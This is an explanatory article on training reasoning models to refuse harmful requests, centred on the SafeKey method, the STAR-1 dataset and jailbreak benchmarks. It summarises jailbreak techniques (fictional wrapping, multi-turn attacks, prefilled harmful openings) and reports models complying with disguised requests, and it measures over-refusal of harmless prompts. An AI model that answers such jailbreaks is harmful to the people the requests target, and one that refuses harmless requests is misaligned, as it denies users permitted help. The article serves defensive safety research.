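# Training reasoning models on the sentence or token where they decide to refuse or comply

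## How a reasoning model comes to refuse, and what a training loss can act on

A reasoning model is a large language model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 made the design familiar, mostly through mathematics and programming, where the extra writing raises accuracy. Developers also train these models to refuse some requests, such as requests for help stealing bank details, and a model can decide to refuse while it is still reasoning. Several research groups hold that one small part of the reasoning, a sentence or even a token, determines whether the model refuses a harmful request or complies, and they have built training methods that focus on that part.

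### From prompt to answer

A language model generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software samples one and adds it to the text the model uses for the next step. An ordinary chat model starts its answer right after the user's prompt. A reasoning model first writes a reasoning trace, also called the chain of thought, between two markers, and then writes its answer. It generates both by the same process, which doesn't force the answer to follow from the trace.

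A chat model without reasoning has to choose between "Sorry" and "Sure" at the end of the prompt. Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2026), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, point out that a reasoning model can decide later, during its reasoning trace. Some prompts may be so plainly harmful that every trace ends in refusal, so the trace doesn't affect the decision. On a borderline prompt, one trace may open with a worry and end in refusal, while another may open with a plan for the answer and end in compliance. The decision can also change at the very end of the trace. Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, found that in some poorly aligned models, internal signs of refusal stay strong through most of the trace and collapse in its last few tokens.

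The word "decide" can be made precise with a probability. Let $q_t$ be the probability that the model ends in refusal if it continues from the prompt and the first $t$ tokens of a trace. The outcome is settled once $q_t$ comes close to 0 or 1 and stays there. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (Ri, Panigrahi and Arora, 2026) calls the outcome "locked" when this probability is at most 0.05 or at least 0.95. Because the model samples each token from its own distribution, $q_t$ equals the probability-weighted average of the possible values of $q_{t+1}$. So a sentence can raise the probability of refusal only if the model might have written something else that lowered it. If the probability is already 0.99 when the prompt ends, about one trace in a hundred ends in compliance, and the sentences in the trace usually have little effect on the outcome.

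Training can therefore make a model safer either by making it more likely to write a sentence expressing concern in its reasoning trace, or by making it more likely to refuse whatever the trace contains. A benchmark that counts refusals doesn't distinguish between the two.

### The ordinary loss, and how it dilutes a sentence

Most of the methods start from supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The developer collects prompts with good responses and adjusts the model's parameters so that it gives a higher probability to each next token of those responses. For a prompt $x$ and a target response of $N$ tokens, trace and answer together, the quantity to minimise is

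$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $\theta$ stands for the parameters, $y_t$ for the target token at position $t$ and $y_{<t}$ for the target tokens before it. A token to which the model already gives a probability of 0.9 costs about 0.1, and one at 0.03 costs about 3.5. Prompt tokens cost nothing, because the software masks them out. *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes this masking along with a common bug: some widely used training packages average within each small batch and then average the averages, so that a token in a batch of short responses counts for more than it should.

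Apart from such slips, every response token has the same weight. *VCORE* (2025), a paper on reweighting reasoning data, explains that this default gives an unbiased estimate of the gradient (the direction in which to adjust the parameters) for the whole population of such text. But it also gives a token that decides the outcome no more weight than a comma.

Suppose that a trace runs to 400 tokens and that one sentence of 10 tokens settles whether the model refuses. If all tokens cost about the same, that sentence carries 10/400, or 2.5%, of the loss. Now multiply the cost of its tokens by a weight $w$. With $k$ tokens in the sentence and $N$ in the trace, its share becomes

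$$\frac{wk}{(N-k)+wk}$$

and a fivefold weight gives 50/440, about 11%. To bring the sentence up to half of the loss would take a weight of 39. In a trace of 4,000 tokens the same sentence starts at 0.25%, and a fivefold weight lifts it only to 1.2%. Islam, Alam and Surdeanu (2026), in *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails*, make this argument about guardrails, which are separate models that label a prompt safe or unsafe. There the label takes up a token or so at the end of a long piece of reasoning, and an error in the label matters far more than a clumsy phrase on the way to it.

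Loss varies widely from token to token, although the arithmetic treats it as about the same. Li, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy*, measured the loss on each token while training models on traces for about 500,000 mathematics problems. In the run on DeepSeek-R1's traces, about 55% of tokens had a loss below 0.1 before training, and about 75% did afterwards. The tokens with higher loss included words that turn the reasoning in a new direction, such as "Perhaps" and "Another". The average loss on a representative group of these words fell from 3.54 before training to 1.53 after it, which corresponds to a typical probability rising from about 3% to about 22%.

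If a decisive sentence contains such words, plain SFT already gives it more weight than its length suggests. Suppose its ten tokens have a loss of 2 each and the other 390 have a loss of 0.4 each. The sentence then accounts for 20 of 176 units of loss, about 11%, though it is only 2.5% of the tokens. Numbers from mathematics may not carry over to safety traces, but the direction seems right. But once the model reliably produces the sentence on the training prompts, its tokens have almost no loss, so multiplying that loss by five adds very little.

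### Hidden states, heads and probes

A loss can act on a model's hidden states as well as on tokens. As the model processes a token, each layer produces a hidden state, which is a long list of numbers for that token. The model computes the next-token probabilities from the last layer's hidden state. Each state depends on all the earlier text, so the state at the end of a prompt can hold information about the whole prompt, including whether it asks for something harmful.

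A very simple classifier can often read such information out. Yin and colleagues use logistic regression:

$$P(\text{refusal} \mid h_t) = \sigma(w^\top h_t + b)$$

Here $h_t$ is the hidden state at position $t$, $w$ holds one weight for each number in $h_t$, $b$ is a constant, and $\sigma$ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. Researchers use this formula in two ways that are easy to confuse.

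Training a probe does not change the model's behavior. The researcher freezes the model, fits $w$ and $b$ on examples whose outcome is known, and checks the classifier on new ones. Yin and colleagues fitted theirs on 256 examples and reached a validation accuracy above 95%. This accuracy measures how well an outside classifier can predict the outcome from the hidden states.

An auxiliary head is a classifier trained together with the model during fine-tuning, so its errors also change the model's hidden states. The researcher discards the head afterwards, but its effect on the model's parameters remains. *SafeKey* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) adds two such heads to the SFT loss and focuses on the first sentence after the model restates the request. A head can influence the hidden states at prompt tokens, where the SFT loss has no term of its own, but it doesn't by itself ensure that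 the model will use the clearer information in those states when it writes. Reasoning-to-Defend instead puts the judgement into the text by having the model write a safety tag after each reasoning step.

### STAR-1, the common training set

All of these losses need examples, and SafeKey takes them from STAR-1, a dataset first released in April 2025 and described in *STAR-1* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2026). The team gathered 529,816 harmful instructions from 18 sources and removed near-duplicates, which left 40,961. OpenAI's GPT-4o sorted these into eight categories of harm. DeepSeek-R1 then received each instruction with a written policy for its category, and produced a trace in which it reasoned from the policy to an answer. GPT-4o scored the results on three criteria, and the team kept only the 2,368 with full marks on all three. They then cut these to 1,000, keeping categories and sources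 in balance.

Training a model with 8 billion parameters for five passes over those 1,000 examples takes about 45 minutes on eight graphics cards. Across five models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 (smaller models that learned to imitate its output), the share of safe responses rose by 40 percentage points on average.

In one experiment, the team deleted the reasoning traces from the training examples, kept the answers and trained again. The share of safe responses fell from 90.3% to 54.1% for a model of 1.5 billion parameters, from 93.3% to 79.2% at 7 billion and from 94.6% to 89.5% at 8 billion. So the loss on the trace tokens contributes a good deal to safety, especially in small models. The experiment doesn't show which of those tokens matter, because it removes them all together.

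### Attack success and over-refusal

The usual measure of safety is the attack success rate, the share of harmful prompts that the model answers instead of refusing. Some test prompts make the harmful request directly, while others are jailbreaks, which wrap it in a fiction, a role or a long conversation to get around the model's refusal training. Papers often report the two separately because a model may refuse nearly all direct requests and still answer jailbreaks.

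Over-refusal, the opposite error, is refusing a harmless request, such as a question about how to kill a frozen computer process. A model that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero, so that rate means little without the over-refusal rate. When Wang and colleagues trained on the 1,000 harmful prompts alone, two of their models answered only 68.9% of the harmless but alarming-looking prompts in a test called XSTest. After they added 915 harmless prompts modelled on the harmful ones, the share answered rose to 78.1%, but the share of safe responses to harmful prompts fell from 94.0% to 90.3%.

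One can picture the tendency to refuse as a score, with the model refusing any request that scores above a cut-off. If training only lowers the cut-off, the model refuses more of everything, so attack success falls and over-refusal rises. Both rates can fall together only if the model gets better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. Ideally, a method that strengthens the moment of decision would produce that improvement.

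Comparing attack success across papers is risky, because the judges differ. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) warns that apparent progress between studies can depend substantially on the judge. Wang and colleagues used Llama Guard, a classifier that marks a response safe or unsafe. Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4o score responses from 1 to 5, and their harmfulness rate counts only the fives. Both teams tested the 8-billion-parameter distilled model before any safety training, on benchmarks with the same names and the same numbers of prompts:

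| Benchmark | Prompts | Unsafe according to Llama Guard (Wang and colleagues) | Scored 5 by GPT-4o (Zhou and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| StrongREJECT | 313 | 40.9% | 26.5% |
| JBB-Behaviors | 100 | 58.0% | 32.0% |
| WildChat | 370 | 31.6% | 53.0% |
| WildJailbreak | 250 | 46.8% | 72.8% |

The gap changes direction, so no single correction factor would turn one column into the other. Part of the gap may come from Zhou and colleagues judging the trace along with the answer, and part from how each team generated its responses. The prompts can also mislead. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) criticises test sets whose "harmful" prompts are harmless on inspection, so that answering them counts as a successful attack.

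### Evidence that a passage decides

Claims about decisive sentences and tokens rest on evidence of three grades, and papers slide between them easily.

The weakest evidence that a kind of sentence causes refusal is co-occurrence, meaning that traces containing such a sentence tend to end in refusal. Zhou and colleagues found their key sentence this way, by reading traces. But the prompt may produce both the sentence and the refusal. A request for bomb plans can lead the model to write a worried remark and then refuse, and it might have refused just as surely without the remark.

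The evidence for prediction is stronger. Ri and colleagues trained a probe on the hidden state at the first token of the trace, and it predicted the final outcome well above chance in four models. The hidden state therefore contains information about the outcome at that point, but the model may not use it. A probe can also succeed by detecting the prompt's topic when topic and outcome are correlated.

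To intervene is to change one thing, let the model continue writing, and see whether the outcome changes. Only this grade of evidence shows cause. Yamaguchi and colleagues took a request about identity theft and stolen credit cards, set the opening sentence of the trace, and had a distilled model complete it 15 times. The answers averaged 0.98 on a compliance scale from 0 to 1 when the opening had the model trying to figure out how someone might commit the crime, and 0.00 when it had someone asking the model how to do it. The team had picked prompts whose outcome already varied from trace to trace, so the result shows that an opening sentence can determine whether the model refuses, but not how often it does. Yin and colleagues instead intervened inside the network, switching off about 3% of the attention heads, which carry information from one token position to another. Attack success fell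 below 10%.

Fine-tuning is also an intervention, but an imprecise one because it changes all the parameters at once. If attack success falls after a researcher adds loss weight to one sentence, the training caused the fall, but the choice of sentence may have mattered little. The extra loss might have made refusal more likely everywhere, or the same weight on another sentence might have worked equally well. To distinguish these possibilities, the researcher needs to either run a control that puts the weight on a different passage of the same length, or replace the sentence in the trained model's reasoning trace and let the model continue from there.

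## SafeKey and the first sentence after the model restates the request

SafeKey places the decisive moment in one sentence. Zhou and colleagues at two University of California campuses, Cisco Research and Yale presented it in November 2025 at EMNLP, a large conference on language processing. Models that they had trained with SFT on safety examples refused almost every direct harmful request, but still answered many jailbreaks of kinds that the training data lacked. The team read the traces behind those failures to find out where the models went wrong.

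### The pattern in the traces

A trace from one of the distilled DeepSeek-R1 models usually opens with a query restatement ($U$), in which the model puts the request in its own words. The key sentence ($K$) comes next and is the first sentence of the model's reasoning about how to respond. Some key sentences express a worry, such as "Hmm, this is concerning." Others start on the task, for instance with "First, I need to think about" followed by whatever knowledge the request calls for. Traces with a worried key sentence tended to end safely, while traces with a planning sentence tended to end in a harmful answer. SafeKey calls the worried sentence a safety "aha moment".

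To check how general the pattern was, they sampled 30 responses from the distilled model with 8 billion parameters (8B) and 30 from the same model after SFT on STAR-1. The prompts came from JBB-Behaviors, a benchmark of direct harmful requests. They marked by hand whether each response began with a restatement and whether the next sentence indicated the safety of the whole response. All 60 began with a restatement. The next sentence indicated the outcome in 26 of the original model's 30 responses (86.7%) and in all 30 from the fine-tuned model.

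The samples are small, so the 95% confidence interval for 26 out of 30 runs from about 69% to 96%. The perfect score is also weak evidence, because the fine-tuned model gave a worst-scoring response to only 3.0% of the full 100 prompts. A sample of 30 therefore probably contains at most one harmful response, and a reader who guessed "safe" every time would nearly always be right. The original model's 86.7% is more informative because that model gave a worst-scoring response to 32.0% of the prompts. The team also found responses in which the original model thought about safety at the start and answered anyway, and attributed these to insufficient safety training.

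The annotation also covers only one sentence in the trace, so it can't show that this sentence predicts the outcome better than the one before it or the one five sentences later.

### Judging a request from its restatement alone

SafeKey also reports that in many successful jailbreaks, the model's restatement of the request made the harmful purpose plain, even though the prompt had wrapped it in a story.

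To measure this, Zhou and colleagues ran two sets of jailbreaks against the fine-tuned 8B model. WildJailbreak prompts disguise a request in a single message, while X-Teaming is an automated method that spreads an attack over several turns. From the traces of successful attacks, they extracted 148 of the model's restatements of the request. They found the end of each one by searching for typical openings of a key sentence, such as a new paragraph starting with "First", and removed by hand any planning text that remained. They then gave each restatement, without the original prompt, to the fine-tuned model and to GPT-4o and asked whether the user's intent was safe. The fine-tuned model, which had complied with all 148 requests, correctly judged 119 of them (80.4%) to be unsafe, compared with 59.9% for GPT-4o.

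SafeKey concludes that the restatement of the request contains useful safety information that the fine-tuned model fails to use. The paper suggests that SFT leads a model to memorise training examples without fully learning to use its own reasoning.

That conclusion is plausible, but the experiment leaves out two comparisons. All 148 requests were harmful, so "accuracy" here is the share that the judge called unsafe, and a judge that called everything unsafe would score 100%. The fine-tuned model had seen 1,000 harmful requests in training and tended to refuse too often, answering only 82.6% of XSTest's harmless prompts. Testing restatements of harmless requests would have shown how much of the 80.4% came from telling harmful requests apart from harmless ones. The team also didn't ask the model the same question about the full jailbreak prompts. If it had called those unsafe just as often,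 the result would be due to the direct question, which makes the model consider safety, and the restatement would have added little.

Based on these observations, the team used two training losses. One is meant to make the information about harm clearer in the model's hidden states before it writes the key sentence, and the other is meant to make the model draw more on its restatement when it writes that sentence.

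### Splitting the training traces

Both losses require locating the end of the restatement in each training example, all of which come from STAR-1. Zhou and colleagues gave each trace to GPT-4o with three worked examples and asked for the number of the restatement's last sentence. The next sentence is the key sentence. They then reviewed by hand the restatements of three or more sentences, which made up less than 10% of the data. They list this manual review as a limitation because it grows with the size of the training set, and suggest taking a majority vote among several language models instead.

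A simpler way to find safety sentences is to search for words. *RAPO* (2026), a paper on preference training for safe reasoning, splits each trace at full stops and counts a sentence as safety reasoning if it contains any string on a short list, including "harm", "risk", "illegal" and "cannot". The paper reports that this is accurate enough for measuring how much safety reasoning a trace contains. The word search would work poorly for SafeKey because it misses sentences like "Hmm, this is concerning", which contains none of the listed strings, and counts any sentence with the word "pharmacy", which contains "harm". It also finds safety sentences anywhere in the trace, whereas SafeKey defines its sentence by position and accepts whatever the model wrote there.

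Because SafeKey defines the key sentence by its position, that sentence doesn't have to contain the decision to refuse or comply. In two of the three worked examples that the team gave GPT-4o, the key sentence announces a check against the safety policies, and one of those two examples is a harmless request about trustworthy websites for reporting child exploitation. A key sentence such as "First, I should consider the policies" can therefore come before a refusal or a helpful answer. A loss on such a sentence teaches the model to begin a check, which should help against jailbreaks but doesn't by itself teach the model what to conclude.

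### Two heads that classify the request

The loss aimed at the hidden states uses two auxiliary heads, which the team calls the Dual-Path Safety Head. Both heads predict whether the user's request is harmful. The prompt head works from the average of the model's last-layer hidden states over the prompt and the restatement together. The restatement head works from the average over the restatement alone. Each is a single linear layer. Write $\bar h_{x,U}$ and $\bar h_U$ for the two averages and $w_1, w_2, b_1, b_2$ for the heads' own parameters. With the same function $\sigma$ as in a probe, the heads' estimates of the probability that the request is harmful are

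$$s_1 = \sigma(w_1^\top \bar h_{x,U} + b_1), \qquad s_2 = \sigma(w_2^\top \bar h_U + b_2)$$

With $z = 1$ for a harmful request and $z = 0$ for a harmless one, the loss is the usual one for a yes-or-no prediction:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{head}} = -\sum_{i=1}^{2}\beta_i\big[z\log s_i + (1-z)\log(1-s_i)\big], \qquad \beta_1=\beta_2=0.5$$

The training data supplies the label $z$, which describes the request and says nothing about the response.

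The arithmetic of averaging explains why the restatement has a head of its own. Suppose a prompt runs to 300 tokens and the restatement to 40. The restatement then supplies only 40 of the 340 hidden states in the prompt head's average, about 12%. For the restatement head, the effect of the loss on the hidden state $h_t$ at one restatement token is

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial h_t} = \frac{\beta_2\,(s_2 - z)\,w_2}{40}$$

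and the prompt head's effect on the same token has 340 in place of 40. If the two heads make equal errors and have weights of similar size, the restatement head changes each restatement token's state 8.5 times as strongly. The two paths still share information, since the model computes the restatement's hidden states with the prompt in view.

Neither head has a loss term for the key sentence. They act only on positions before it, in the hope that clearer states there will lead the model to write a better sentence.

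### Hiding the prompt

Zhou and colleagues expected that the model might still ignore the clearer information when it came to write. Their other loss, Query-Mask Modeling, addresses this. In an extra pass over a training example, the software blocks attention to the prompt, so the model can use only the restatement to predict the key sentence. The loss counts the tokens of the key sentence and no others:

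$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{mask}} = -\sum_{t \in K}\log p_\theta(y_t \mid M, U, y_{<t})$$

Here $M$ is the masked prompt and $y_{<t}$ denotes the tokens of the key sentence before position $t$. Because the model cannot see the prompt, it can lower this loss only by using more of the information in the restatement. DeepSeek-R1 wrote the restatements in the training data while given a safety policy, so the model trains on R1's careful summaries rather than its own.

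### The combined loss, with numbers

The team adds both terms to the ordinary SFT loss with a weight of 0.2 each:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} + 0.2\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{head}} + 0.2\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{mask}}$$

Take a harmful request whose response, trace and answer together, runs to 400 tokens, with a key sentence of 10 tokens. Suppose the ordinary loss averages 0.60 per token. The prompt head puts the probability of harm at 0.8, which costs $-\log 0.8 = 0.22$, and the restatement head puts it at 0.6, which costs 0.51. With weights of 0.5, the head loss is 0.37. With the prompt hidden, suppose that the tokens of the key sentence cost 1.5 each on average. The total is

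$$0.60 + 0.2 \times 0.37 + 0.2 \times 1.5 = 0.60 + 0.07 + 0.30 = 0.97$$

This calculation averages the loss over the key-sentence tokens, as training software usually does. The paper's formula sums it instead, which would make the last term $0.2 \times 15 = 3.0$ and let it dominate the total. Under averaging, each key-sentence token has a weight of $0.2/10 = 0.02$ in the masked pass, eight times its weight of $1/400 = 0.0025$ in the ordinary loss.

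SafeKey adds the new loss terms only after 60% of training because it found that adding them earlier could harm the model's ordinary learning. It trained three models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, all with a batch size of 128. The 8B and 14B models made five passes over the data, and the 7B model, which learned more slowly, made ten. Five passes over STAR-1's 1,915 examples, harmful and harmless together, take about 75 parameter updates, so the new losses act in only about the last 30. Each baseline is the same model trained on the same data for the same number of passes with the ordinary loss alone.

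### Results on three models

The team measured harmfulness on six test sets. StrongREJECT and JBB-Behaviors contain direct harmful requests, and WildChat contains harmful messages that real users sent to a chatbot. The fourth set is 250 disguised prompts from WildJailbreak. The fifth is 143 multi-turn conversations that had succeeded against other models or the untrained 8B model. For the sixth, a prefilling attack, the team forced the response to each of 121 prompts to begin with the first 20 tokens of a harmful response that the untrained 8B model had written.

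The table gives the plain average of the harmfulness rate over the six sets, and the share of harmless XSTest prompts that each model answered.

| Model | Harmfulness, untrained | Harmfulness, SFT | Harmfulness, SafeKey | XSTest answered, untrained | XSTest answered, SFT | XSTest answered, SafeKey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 51.9% | 25.6% | 17.8% | 94.4% | 77.2% | 70.4% |
| 8B | 49.5% | 23.2% | 16.3% | 96.8% | 82.6% | 78.2% |
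| 14B | 36.9% | 17.6% | 11.1% | 97.4% | 87.4% | 83.2% |

SafeKey reduces harmfulness by 6.5 to 7.8 percentage points beyond SFT, which is 30% to 37% of what remains after SFT. Zhou and colleagues' abstract reports a larger reduction of "9.6%", which is in percentage points and covers only four sets: WildChat, WildJailbreak, the multi-turn conversations and the prefilling attack. The team calls these sets out-of-distribution, meaning they differ in kind from the training data. On the other two sets, the SFT models already had harmfulness rates of 3.0% or less, which left little room for improvement. The 9.6 is the average of reductions of 10.1, 9.4 and 9.2 points across the three models. Recomputing the 7B figure from the team's results for each set gives 10.5, a negligible difference.

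The gains vary a good deal by attack. On WildJailbreak the rate fell from 42.0% to 22.4% for the 7B model, from 27.6% to 18.0% at 8B and from 20.8% to 10.8% at 14B. On the multi-turn conversations, safety training had made the 8B model slightly worse, raising its rate from 42.7% to 48.3%, and SafeKey brought it roughly back to where it began, at 39.9%. The team names multi-turn attacks as a remaining weakness. They report no error bars, and chance alone could produce the 8.4-point drop, which amounts to 12 of 143 conversations, though the rate fell in all three models. The study also used a fixed set of attacks and did not search for new ones against the finished SafeKey models.

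Most of SafeKey's improvement seems to come from responses that became refusals or close to it, rather than from responses whose score fell only from 5 to 4. The harmfulness rate can't distinguish the two because it counts only responses with the worst score, 5. A response that scores 4 still contains prohibited content, though it doesn't directly fulfil the request. For the 8B model, the rate fell by 6.9 points and the average score fell by 0.25, from 2.40 to 2.15. If all those responses had gone from 5 to 4, the average would have fallen by only 0.07, and if all had gone from 5 to 1, it would have fallen by 0.28.

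The team compared GPT-4o's ratings with their own on 100 responses and agreed on 92%. They disagreed most often when the trace disclosed harmful information but the response carried a disclaimer. Human raters counted these responses as harmful, while GPT-4o gave them a 4, which doesn't count toward the harmfulness rate. On 50 of the responses, all to WildJailbreak prompts, human raters found 19 harmful ones, of which GPT-4o caught 17 and Llama Guard 13. This helps explain why the STAR-1 team, which used Llama Guard, reported a much lower rate for the untrained 8B model on WildJailbreak.

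SafeKey increased over-refusal. The share of XSTest prompts that the model answered fell by a further 6.8, 4.4 and 4.2 points, in order of size, after SFT had already reduced it by 10 to 17 points. For each point of harmfulness removed, the 8B model lost 0.54 points on XSTest with SFT and 0.64 with SafeKey's extra reduction. The figures are 0.65 and 0.87 for the 7B model and 0.52 and 0.65 for the 14B model. Some worsening is expected, because SFT has already dealt with the easy cases, but the pattern resembles a lower cut-off for refusal more than better judgement of harm. This is a little surprising, since the heads learn to separate harmful requests from harmless ones that the STAR-1 team modelled on them. The SafeKey team attributes the over-refusal to training data that covers too few borderline cases. They didn't compare SafeKey with an SFT model adjusted to refuse equally often on XSTest,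 so it's hard to say how much of the safety gain comes from better judgement.

Performance on other tasks changed little. The average score on coding, mathematics and general-knowledge tests rose from 68.2 to 68.6 for the 7B model and from 79.5 to 80.6 for the 14B model, but fell from 69.1 to 67.1 for the 8B model.

### Which loss does the work

The team also trained each model with only one of the new losses, and ran a control to see whether query masking helps only because the model gets extra practice on the key sentence. In the control they added an ordinary loss on the tokens of the key sentence, with the prompt in view, at the same weight of 0.2 and during the same part of training. They report the control only as an average over the three models. The figures are average harmfulness rates over the six sets:

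| Training | 7B | 8B | 14B | Mean of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT alone | 25.6% | 23.2% | 17.6% | 22.1% |
| SFT and extra loss on the key sentence | | | | 22.4% |
| SFT and query masking | 24.8% | 22.3% | 14.2% | 20.4% |
| SFT and the two heads | 18.5% | 16.7% | 11.6% | 15.6% |
| SFT, heads and query masking (SafeKey) | 17.8% | 16.3% | 11.1% | 15.1% |

The heads alone give 91% to 94% of SafeKey's gain over SFT in each model. Query masking alone gains 0.8 points at 7B, 0.9 at 8B and 3.4 at 14B, but only 0.4 to 0.7 points when added to the heads. Zhou and colleagues call the two objectives complementary, and the full method has the lowest average in every model. But at 14B the heads and masking gain 6.0 and 3.4 points separately and only 6.5 together, so the two losses largely fix the same failures there. Adding masking to the heads at 14B also leaves the average harmfulness score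 unchanged at 1.96. Masking's clearest contribution beyond the heads is on WildJailbreak for the 7B model, where the rate falls from 26.4% to 22.4%.

The extra loss on the key sentence did not make the models safer, as the average went from 22.1% to 22.4%. This control is direct evidence on whether a method should target the sentence itself, because it only raises the weight on that sentence. The increase in weight was substantial. In the worked example above, with a key sentence of 10 tokens in a response of 400 and with averaging, each of those tokens goes from a weight of 0.0025 to 0.0225, a ninefold increase. If all tokens have the same loss, the key sentence's share of the response loss rises from 2.5% to about 19%. If the code sums over the sentence instead, the share is about two thirds.

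One explanation is that by 60% of the way through training, the loss on the key sentence's tokens is already close to zero for the training prompts. The failures occur on jailbreaks outside the training data, where the model doesn't recognize that it should raise a safety concern. More practice at writing the sentence in familiar cases wouldn't fix that. This would also explain why query masking works better, even though it trains on the same tokens at the same weight. Hiding the prompt makes the sentence hard to predict again, so the model still has something to learn.

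Another explanation is that the key sentence has little influence on the outcome and mostly reflects what the model has already concluded. The control can't distinguish between the two explanations, since extra weight on the sentence would have no effect under either.

The success of the heads is easier to interpret. They train the model to represent, at the prompt and restatement, whether a request is harmful, and their loss includes no tokens from the key sentence. The model still became much safer, even without query masking, so the clearer representations evidently affect what it writes. Most of SafeKey's benefit thus comes from training on positions before the key sentence. That fits the team's account, in which better information leads to a better key sentence, but it fits equally well with a model that settles on refusal earlier and would refuse whatever its next sentence was. SafeKey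 illustrates the change with a pair of traces but doesn't count how often each trained model writes a key sentence that expresses concern about the request. Those counts would have been a first step toward distinguishing the two explanations.

The team did vary which hidden states the heads use. Using either the prompt head or the restatement head alone gave less safety on average over the three models than using both. The worst variant kept the restatement head and replaced the prompt head's input with the average over every token of the example. The team takes this to mean that early safety signals matter most, but there may be a simpler reason. The full example includes the refusal, so a head that averages over all of it can identify a harmful request by recognising the refusal, which puts little pressure on the earlier states. None of the variants uses the prompt without the restatement,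 so the experiment doesn't show whether a head on the prompt alone would do as well.

### Attention, head loss and divergence from the original model

Zhou and colleagues offer three measurements to explain how SafeKey works. The one closest to their theory concerns attention. They took 20 prompts from StrongREJECT and 20 from WildJailbreak, generated responses with the fine-tuned 8B model, and marked the key sentence in each by hand. They then ran these texts through the SFT model and the SafeKey model and measured how much attention the tokens of the key sentence pay to the restatement:

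$$A_{KU} = \frac{1}{|K|}\sum_{i \in K}\sum_{j \in U} a_{ij}$$

where $a_{ij}$ is the attention weight from token $i$ to token $j$ in the last layer, averaged over attention heads. SafeKey raised this quantity on both prompt sets, while attention to the prompt stayed at about 0.40. But the rise is small. All four values, for two models on two sets, lie between 0.085 and 0.094. A change of less than 0.01 in one layer, on 40 prompts, is weak support for the claim that the restatement influences the key sentence more, and an attention weight is in any case only a rough guide to influence, because it leaves out what the model does with the information it collects.

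The head-loss analysis tests whether the heads change the model. The team froze the language model and trained a variant in which the heads could learn from the hidden states but not change them. In the 8B and 14B models, the loss of these detached heads stayed roughly constant, while the loss in normal training was consistently lower. So normal training changes the hidden states in a way that makes harmful requests easier to pick out, but this doesn't show that the original states lacked the information. The paper gives one learning rate, 0.00001, which suits a large pretrained model. If the team also used it for the new linear layers, those layers would barely move from their random starting values in a short run. The probe that Yin and colleagues fitted to frozen models worked well, which is a reason to suspect that the detached heads were undertrained, though the comparison is loose because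 that probe predicted the model's refusal rather than the harmfulness of the request.

The third measurement uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which gives the difference between two probability distributions $p$ and $q$ over the next token:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_{v} p(v)\log\frac{p(v)}{q(v)}$$

The sum runs over every token $v$ in the vocabulary and is zero when the two distributions are identical. The team took harmful responses that the untrained models had written to StrongREJECT and JBB-Behaviors prompts. At each of the first 50 tokens, they compared the untrained model's next-token distribution with the distribution after SFT or SafeKey training. For both the 7B and the 8B model, SafeKey training moved the distribution further from the untrained model's than SFT did at every position.

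A larger divergence along a harmful response is desirable, since a safer model should be readier to leave that path. But the measure doesn't show the direction of the change, and it would also rise if training had simply disturbed the model more. Where the divergence occurs could help show where the model decides. The first 50 tokens of a trace include the restatement and, in most cases, the key sentence, and SafeKey's extra divergence is present from the start. If the method worked mainly by changing the key sentence, much of the difference should appear where that sentence begins. However, key sentences start at different positions in different traces, so averaging by position could blur such a peak. Aligning the traces at the start of the key sentence would have settled the matter.

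### The missing test: replace the sentence and regenerate

None of the SafeKey experiments replaces the key sentence in a trace and lets the model continue, although a technique for doing this was available. *Effectively Controlling Reasoning Models through Thinking Intervention* (2025) describes a method that inserts a sentence such as "I am a safe and responsible assistant" when a chosen string appears in the trace as the model writes it. The model then continues from the altered text. The sentence can go at the start of the reasoning, at its end, or after a word like "wait". The paper uses this method to steer models, but inserting a worried or a planning sentence just after the restatement would directly test SafeKey's claim.

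The test matters because a benchmark score mixes several quantities. Let $p$ be the probability that a model writes a worried key sentence on some harmful prompt, $a$ the probability that it refuses after a worried sentence, and $b$ the probability that it refuses after any other sentence. Then

$$P(\text{refusal}) = p\,a + (1-p)\,b$$

Suppose that after SFT $p = 0.6$, $a = 0.95$ and $b = 0.3$, so the model refuses 69% of the time, and that SafeKey raises this to 80%. It could have done so by raising $p$ to 0.77, as the key-sentence account predicts, or by leaving $p$ alone and raising $b$ to 0.575, so that the model refuses more often even after a key sentence that starts on the task. The benchmark score would be 80% in both cases, but inserting the same key sentences into the SFT and SafeKey models and counting refusals would give $a$ and $b$ for each.

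The prefilling attack comes closest to such an intervention because it fixes the first 20 tokens of the response for every model. These tokens probably fall within the restatement, before the key sentence. From the same openings, the 8B model gave a worst-scoring response 24.0% of the time after SFT and 12.4% of the time after SafeKey. The heads alone also brought the rate to 12.4%. So part of SafeKey's benefit remains when the model doesn't choose the opening of its trace. The rates alone aren't enough to determine what the models wrote next or whether the key sentence made the difference.

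Such a test would also have to distinguish a phrase that expresses concern from an actual change of plan. *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (2026), a study of "aha moments" in reasoning generally, counts a shift only if the trace contains both an explicit cue, such as "wait", and a material revision of the plan, such as rejecting an earlier hypothesis or switching methods. When the study adds a cue before a second attempt at a problem, it repeats the experiment with different wordings to check that the effect doesn't depend on one phrase. SafeKey's annotation does not require both a cue and a revision, and some of the original model's traces raised safety at the start but still ended in an answer.

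Zhou and colleagues illustrate this with a pair of traces. The prompt sets a story in a dystopian society and asks how to use someone else's credit card without attracting attention. The SFT model writes that this is illegal and amounts to identity theft, then that the rules might differ in a hypothetical world, and gives advice. The SafeKey model writes "But wait, isn't this related to illegal activity?", refers to the policies and refuses.

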